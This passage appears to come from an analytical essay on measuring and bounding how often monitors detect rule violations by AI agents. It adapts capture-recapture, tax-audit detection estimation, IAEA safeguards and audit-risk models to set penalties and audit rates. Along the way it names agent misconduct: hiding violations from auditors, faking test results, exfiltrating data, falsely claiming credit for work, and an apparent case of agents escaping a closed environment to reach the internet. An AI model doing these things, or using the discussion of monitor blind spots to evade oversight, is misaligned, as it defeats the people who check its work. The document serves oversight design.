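A provider cannot always audit an action afterwards. Its privacy rules may forbid storing the material an auditor would need, or it may have to decide whether to audit before asking a user to approve the action. In those cases, it has to keep the audit hidden from the agent until the agent has acted. Neither auditing afterwards nor hiding the audit helps if the agent also hides the violation from the auditor. Such misses need the correction described earlier.

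If agents misbehaved more in audited runs, the estimated violation rate would be too high. That is the safer mistake for someone setting a sanction, because it makes the monitor look worse than it is.

### Comparing what two monitors catch

A provider that can't afford a close reading of tens of thousands of trajectories can compare the findings of two monitors that examined the same traffic. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish and birds. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

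Suppose one monitor catches 60 confirmed violations and another catches 50, with 40 in common. Of the 50 that the second monitor caught, the first caught 40, which suggests that the first has a catch rate of 80%. If its 60 catches are 80% of all violations, there are 75 in total. In general, if the monitors catch n₁ and n₂ violations, with b caught by both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b} = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75.$$

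Together the monitors caught 70 different violations (60 + 50 − 40), leaving an estimated five that neither caught. Their combined catch rate would be 93%. The standard error of the estimated total is only about three violations, which makes the result look very reliable.

The calculation assumes that the first monitor is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not the second catches it. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the result too optimistic. If agents committed another 30 violations that neither monitor could recognise, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 40 and the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 105 and the combined catch rate 67%.

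Even a moderate correlation between the monitors' misses can make the estimate of missed violations far too low. The earlier pair of monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then out of 1,000 violations, each monitor catches 900, and both catch the same 855. Together they find 945 different violations. The formula gives a total of about 947, which implies that both monitors missed only two violations, when they actually missed 55.

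The same problem affects OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged everything employees reported. In the earlier example, capture-recapture would estimate 280 × 40/40 = 280 total violations and a perfect catch rate, even though agents had committed 1,000.

But the formula will overestimate the total if one monitor specialises in faked test results and the other in data transfers, because they will catch few of the same violations. Mixing kinds of violation can push the estimate in either direction, which is another reason to calculate it separately for each kind. Adding a third monitor helps to show how the misses of different pairs are related, but it can't reveal a blind spot that all three share.

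The assumption is safest when one of the "monitors" is a random audit of all traffic, flagged and unflagged. If a 5% audit finds 24 violations and the monitor had flagged 20 of them, the estimated catch rate is 83%. Because the audit is random, it doesn't favour violations that are easy for the monitor to catch. Auditors may still miss the same violations as the monitor, so the estimate is more trustworthy when they have evidence that the monitor lacks.

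### Learning from differences between inspectors

If two inspectors examine similar cases and one finds twice as many violations, the other is probably missing at least half. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) turned this idea into a general statistical method for estimating how often people break a rule and how often inspectors notice, using only the inspectors' findings.

In its simplest form, let v be the chance that a case contains a violation and d the chance that the inspector detects it. The inspector finds a violation with probability vd. A case with no finding may be innocent or may contain a violation that the inspector missed, so

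$$P(\text{nothing found}) = (1-v) + v(1-d).$$

The method lets v vary with the characteristics of the person inspected and d with those of the inspector. It then estimates the values that best fit all the findings together.

*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied a version of this to random American tax audits for 1982 and 1985, in which an examiner could find all, part or none of the evasion on a return. The model let evasion depend on factors such as income and owning a business, and detection on the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and the examiner's individual record. For each year, 43 examiners had audited enough returns to have their own detection rates.

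The average examiner detected about half of the evaded income. Total evasion can be estimated by multiplying the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 or 1.96 for 1985, though plausible multipliers range from about 1.6 to 2.4. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers.

The IRS has used this method in its official estimates since tax year 2001. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the method raised estimated underreporting by individuals for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the official estimate is therefore tax on income or claims that no examiner had corrected.

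The method compares inspectors well but is much weaker at establishing how many violations all of them miss. Suppose three inspectors each receive 600 randomly assigned flagged trajectories and confirm 150, 120 and 60 violations. Two very different explanations fit these results equally well.

| | If the best reviewer recognises every violation | If the best reviewer recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
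| Real violations in each set of 600 | 150 | 250 |
| First reviewer's detection rate | 100% | 60% |
| Second reviewer's detection rate | 80% | 48% |
| Third reviewer's detection rate | 40% | 24% |
| Average detection rate | 73% | 44% |

The second reviewer is twice as good as the third in both columns, but we can't determine from the data whether the average is 73% or 44%. Feinstein gives a mathematical example of the same problem, in which only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate affects the data. His model avoids this by assuming particular equations for evasion and detection, which amounts to treating the best examiners as a benchmark. Their estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. He therefore advises caution about the absolute rates.

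The model also assumes that some characteristics affect only evasion and others only detection, and that examiners never report evasion where there is none. The basic version assumes that the variation in evasion not explained by those characteristics is unrelated to the unexplained variation in detection. This assumption would fail if people who evade more also hide it better, but Feinstein shows how to relax it.

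These assumptions seem to matter in practice. Feinstein's estimates gave inflated deductions a slightly lower detection rate than hidden income, although examiners expect deductions to be easier to catch because they leave a paper trail. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* points out that the official figures include findings that taxpayers later overturn on appeal, and that the method may magnify them. This could happen because an inspector who makes many false accusations can look unusually good at finding violations.

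Violations that every inspector misses cause the opposite error. GAO describes a pilot in which specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual examiners independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally identified different potential problems from those the examiners found. If the usual examiners never find those problems, the estimate omits them, however many audits it uses.

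For AI agents, the method probably suits the review of flags better than the search for missed violations. Tax evasion is common. Auditors found that about 65% of Americans who reported income from their own unincorporated business had underreported it, so the IRS can learn something about an examiner from as few as 15 audits. In the example at the start of this section, only about one unflagged trajectory in 12,500 contained a violation, so a reviewer would have to read about 125,000 of them to encounter ten. But one in five flags was real, so it is feasible to compare how many real violations different reviewers confirm.

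IRS officials told GAO that they can't easily validate their estimates because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. AI providers also have an advantage here, because they can give the same stored trajectory to any number of reviewers without affecting the evidence. Feinstein suggested that giving reference cases to a few outstanding examiners would help establish the absolute rates. A provider could give such cases to its best investigators, with full logs and plenty of time, and then measure its ordinary reviewers against the results.

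## From an estimate to a rate that a sanction can rely on

Planted violations, random audits and comparisons between reviewers each measure only some of the steps between an act and a sanction. A defecting agent is sanctioned only if every step succeeds, so a penalty based on the success rate of the best-measured step will usually be too small.

Suppose a platform assumes that it detects 99% of defections, and it makes a caught agent give back its gain and pay a penalty of 5% of that gain. By the formula for an agent that forfeits its gain, this deters defection at any detection rate above about 95%. But if the true rate is 77%, as in the earlier four-stage example, a defector keeps its whole gain 23% of the time and pays the penalty 77% of the time. On average it makes 0.23 − 0.77 × 0.05, or about 19% of the gain.

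| True detection rate | Average result of defecting, with a 5% penalty | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | loses 4% of the gain | 1% of the gain |
| 77% | makes 19% | 30% |
| 69% | makes 28% | 45% |
| 10% | makes 90% | 9 times the gain |

The penalty required for deterrence is (1 − p)/p times the gain from defecting, where p is the detection rate. It rises about thirtyfold as p falls from 99% to 77%. The designer's penalty was about five times the required amount at 99%, so it would be too small at 77%.

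Overestimating the detection rate can make defection worthwhile for every agent in the same position. Underestimating it leads to an unnecessarily large penalty, which mostly hurts honest agents that the platform punishes by mistake. That harm is usually easier to tolerate, so the designer should use a lower bound on the rate rather than the best estimate.

### A lower bound for the whole chain

Suppose testers plant 300 violations in monitored traffic and follow each one until someone sanctions the right agent or the case drops out.

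| Stage | Successes | Best estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | 285 of 300 | 95% | 92% |
| A reviewer confirms it | 257 of 285 | 90% | 87% |
| Someone traces it in time | 231 of 257 | 90% | 86% |
| All three | 231 of 300 | 77% | 69% (product of the bounds) |

Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the three is too high is at most 15%, even if the errors are related. The testers can therefore be at least 85% confident that all three bounds hold and that the true rate for the chain is at least their product, 69%. To raise that confidence to 95%, they can calculate each bound at 98.3% confidence, which lowers the product to 67%.

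Testers can multiply the bounds, like the rates themselves, only because each stage received the cases that had passed the one before.

Because the testers followed the same violations through every stage, they can also estimate the overall rate directly from the 231 sanctions in 300 violations. The exact 95% lower bound on that rate is 73%. This is higher than the product of the separate bounds because the product allows for bad luck at every stage at once. Separate bounds are still useful when nobody can test the whole chain, for instance because the last stage is a court case.

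Neither figure accounts for coverage, the share of real defections that happen where a monitor is running, because the testers planted all 300 violations in monitored runs. If one real defection in ten happens in an unmonitored run, the 69% falls to 62%. A provider that keeps records of its unmonitored runs could audit a random sample of them to bound the share of defections that happen there. That would add a fourth bound and reduce the joint confidence to 80%. Without such records, coverage is an assumption, and whoever sets the penalty should say so.

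### Detection goals for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its standard agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", without giving numbers. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that in 1977 an advisory group of technical experts proposed values for how much material counts as significant, how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The group offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

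The amounts and deadlines come from the harm that the inspections are meant to prevent. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The deadlines are based on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors can then work out how many items to check. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the formula

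$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

where N is the number of items in store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a diverter would have to tamper with to collect a significant quantity. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a diverter needs four of them. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of checking at least one of the four must check 44 containers. If each container holds 8 kg, the diverter needs only one, and the inspectors must check 90.

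The same calculation applies to audits of AI agents. If an attack takes 700 trajectories out of a million, a random audit of about 3,300 has a 90% chance of including at least one. If an agent can do the damage in a single trajectory, the provider has to audit 900,000 for the same chance. The auditor must also recognise the violation. The probability of detection, as defined in the glossary, therefore combines selecting the right item with identifying what is wrong with it.

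Researchers can partly measure performance against the nuclear goals. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* (2021) describes a simulation that uses typical inspection data to estimate the probability that inspections detect a diversion. The researchers also measured real fuel elements while removing plates from them, which is much like planting a violation, and used the measurements to check the usual assumptions about instrument error.

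The agency has often fallen short of its goals. Cochran reports that it inspects less often than its deadlines imply, because of limited resources and resistance from member countries. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller found that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. Cochran's figures help explain why. A pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium and cannot account for 0.5% to 1% of it, which is 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times larger with the same percentage error could lose up to ten significant quantities a year without anyone being sure they were gone. Similarly, if a monitor's miss rate stays constant as agent traffic grows, the number of defections it misses can grow too.

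Facilities that a country never declares are a harder problem. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes how Iraq ran a large covert weapons programme, partly close to sites the agency was inspecting. For undeclared activities, Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, expects the agency to set targets for how often its staff carry out particular analyses and visits. Such targets measure effort, not the chance of success. That seems the right choice when nobody can estimate the chance. AI companies could report their searches for unfamiliar misconduct in the same way, but a penalty can't rely on a measure of effort.

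The IAEA doesn't use its detection probabilities to set penalties either. Its glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though the IAEA expects better detection to deter more. So the nuclear goals are a good model for planning inspections, but not a precedent for calculating a penalty from a detection rate.

The method for setting deadlines does carry over to AI agents, and so does a criticism of it. Cochran points out that the agency allows itself a month to detect the loss of plutonium metal that a country could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He adds that even a month leaves too little time for diplomatic pressure to work. A detection deadline therefore has to leave time for a response. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents took more than 30 hours to get from their closed environment into Hugging Face. If responders need six hours to stop a group of agents, a monitor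 has to raise the alarm within 24 hours.

The accounting carries over less well to AI agents. An inspector may notice a shortage when plutonium is stolen, but an agent can copy a file without removing the original.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors plan for misses too, although they start from a different question. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the body that oversees auditors of American public companies, defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. This depends on the risk that the accounts contain one and on detection risk, which is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. The usual shorthand is a product:

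$$\text{audit risk} = \text{risk of misstatement} \times \text{detection risk}.$$

If an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts the risk of misstatement at 50%, the detection risk can be no higher than 10%. If the risk of misstatement is 10%, the detection risk can be as high as 50%. These percentages are illustrative, because the standard requires only an "appropriately low level" of audit risk. It requires more evidence where misstatements are more likely, but it includes no test of how many misstatements an audit would miss, so an auditor could follow it carefully without learning the true detection risk.

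Providers of AI agents could usefully follow auditors in checking hardest where other controls are weakest. But the model is a poor guide to deterrence. In the second case, the auditor meets the target while missing half of all misstatements, so a manager considering falsifying that account has an even chance of going undetected. If fraud is rare there because managers fear the auditor, lighter checks remove the deterrent that keeps it rare. A provider that cuts monitoring wherever its agents behave well could make the same mistake. The detection rate needed for deterrence depends on the gain from defecting and the penalty for being caught, not on how often agents currently defect.

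### What a sample cannot bound, and when an estimate expires

The 69% in the worked example covers the kinds of violation that testers thought to plant. A random audit extends the estimate to whatever auditors recognise. If a fifth of real defections were of a kind that neither group would recognise, the overall detection rate would be 55%, although every test result would stay the same.

More trials of the same sort don't help with this, but a different kind of evidence might. Cochran quotes Miller's view that confidence in detecting illicit enrichment improved dramatically after 1995, when inspectors began to analyse particles that settle on surfaces inside a plant. Enrichment releases particles that are hard to contain, so inspectors don't have to guess how the operator is cheating. Records of outgoing data and computing use could play a similar role for AI agents. They can expose an unfamiliar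 violation, but they don't give an upper limit on how many violations remain undetected.

An estimate also describes only one combination of model, monitor and tasks. It should expire when the developer retrains or replaces the agent's model, when someone changes the monitor's instructions or cut-off, or when agents get new tools or new kinds of work. It should also expire when a sanction begins, because agents or owners may change how they break the rule, and when someone discovers a real violation that no tester had thought of.

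An expiry date is also necessary because some changes go unnoticed. The IAEA (2014) draws a new conclusion about each country every year. According to Cochran, it may also accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no undeclared material, but only while it maintains that finding. AI companies could similarly let lighter monitoring or wider permissions expire when the evidence supporting them expires. A year would be too long for these companies, given how much OpenAI changed its monitoring between March and October 2026.

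A full test after every change may be too expensive, but a small one can reveal a large drop in the monitor's catch rate. Suppose the monitor used to catch 95% of planted violations. After each update, testers plant 60 new ones and withdraw the old estimate if the monitor misses seven or more. If the catch rate has fallen to 85%, they have about a four in five chance of detecting the drop. If the rate hasn't changed, they will withdraw a good estimate only 3% of the time. They would often miss a drop to 90%, so the provider should include a margin for such a drop in the penalty.

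### When the bound is below the threshold

If an agent gains 10 from undetected defection, and detection means forfeiting that gain plus a penalty of 0.5, the detection rate must be above about 95% to deter defection. The lower bound on the estimated rate is only 69%, so the provider can't rely on the penalty.

The provider could raise the penalty to at least 4.5. This is simple if the owner can pay, but it also makes each wrongful penalty nine times as large. A heavier penalty also gives agents more reason to hide what they do, so the detection rate may fall below the 69% that the provider used to set the penalty.

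Reducing the gain avoids both problems. With the penalty still at 0.5, defection is no longer worthwhile once the gain is below about 1.1. The provider could divide a job worth 10 into ten jobs worth 1, each with its own penalty, provided that one shortcut can't collect all ten payments. This works only for gains the provider controls, not for what an outside buyer would pay for stolen data.

Removing a permission prevents the acts that depend on it, so the detection rate for those acts no longer matters. It is the only one of these responses that suits irreversible harm. An agent without access to customer records can't leak them, but it also can't do useful work such as answering questions about a customer's order. Restrictions can also fail, so a provider has to test them as well as its monitors. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through an internal service that was not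 supposed to provide access.

When the bound falls short of the threshold, a reward for disclosure can make up the difference. Defection is worth 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 0.5, or about 2.8, so an agent that weighs the payoffs would accept 3 for reporting the opportunity and not taking it. If 1,000 agents report an opportunity that only 50 would have taken, the provider pays 3,000 to prevent 50 violations, or 60 for each. The provider also has to avoid paying for confessions, because an agent that could earn 3 by breaking a rule and then admitting it would have a reason to break the rule. Waiving the penalty for agents that confess creates no such incentive, but it is not enough here, because keeping quiet is still worth 2.8 on average.

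### Where to spend scarce audits

The provider can also try to raise the detection rate by choosing its audits better. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for benefit and credit fraud, where applicants may lie about their circumstances to get a larger payment. The "agents" in the title are these applicants, but the reasoning also fits AI agents that claim credit for work they have not done.

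In their model, the authority announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. A false claim that pays w and costs w + b when an audit exposes it is worth w − a(w + b) on average, where a is the audit rate. To reduce this value to u, the authority has to audit a share

$$a = \frac{w-u}{w+b}$$

of such claims. One of their simulations has claims that pay 1, 2 and 3, and b can be 1.5. An applicant who honestly qualifies for 1 then has no reason to lie if the authority audits slightly more than 29% of the claims for 2 and 44% of the claims for 3. Claims for 1 need no audits, because nobody gains by making one falsely. In the simulation, about 65% of applicants qualify for 1, 33% for 2 and 2% for 3. If they are all honest, these audit rates cover only about 10% of claims, whereas a uniform rate high enough to deter the same lies would cover 44%.

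A budget of 10% is still too small, because applicants might all lie at once. Suppose the authority can audit 15% of claims and everyone claims 3. Even if it spends the whole budget on them, a false claim is worth 3 − 0.15 × 4.5, or about 2.3. Claiming 2 is worth less, so nobody has a reason to stop claiming 3. Das and colleagues show that this outcome remains possible until the budget exceeds (3 − 2)/4.5, or about 22% of claims. Above that level, the authority can rule it out by committing in advance to move its audits to the top claims if too many people make them.

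Das and colleagues judge each audit policy by the worst outcome that its incentives allow. That may seem pessimistic for strangers filling in benefit forms, but it is more reasonable for copies of one model, which are likely to reason alike and may share a message board.

In this model, doubling an agent's total loss from a caught lie halves the required audit rate, so larger penalties mean fewer audits. When audits cost more than the lies do, the best policy in the model is sometimes to tolerate the lies. A provider could accept that for padded progress reports, but hardly for stolen credentials.

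The model assumes that every audit of a false claim exposes it, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits for future work. If auditors recognise only 80% of false claims, the audit rate for the top claims has to rise from 44% to 56%. If they recognise only 40%, a false claim for 3 is still worth 1.2, compared with 1 for honesty, even when the authority audits every such claim. The provider would then have to improve its audits rather than add more.
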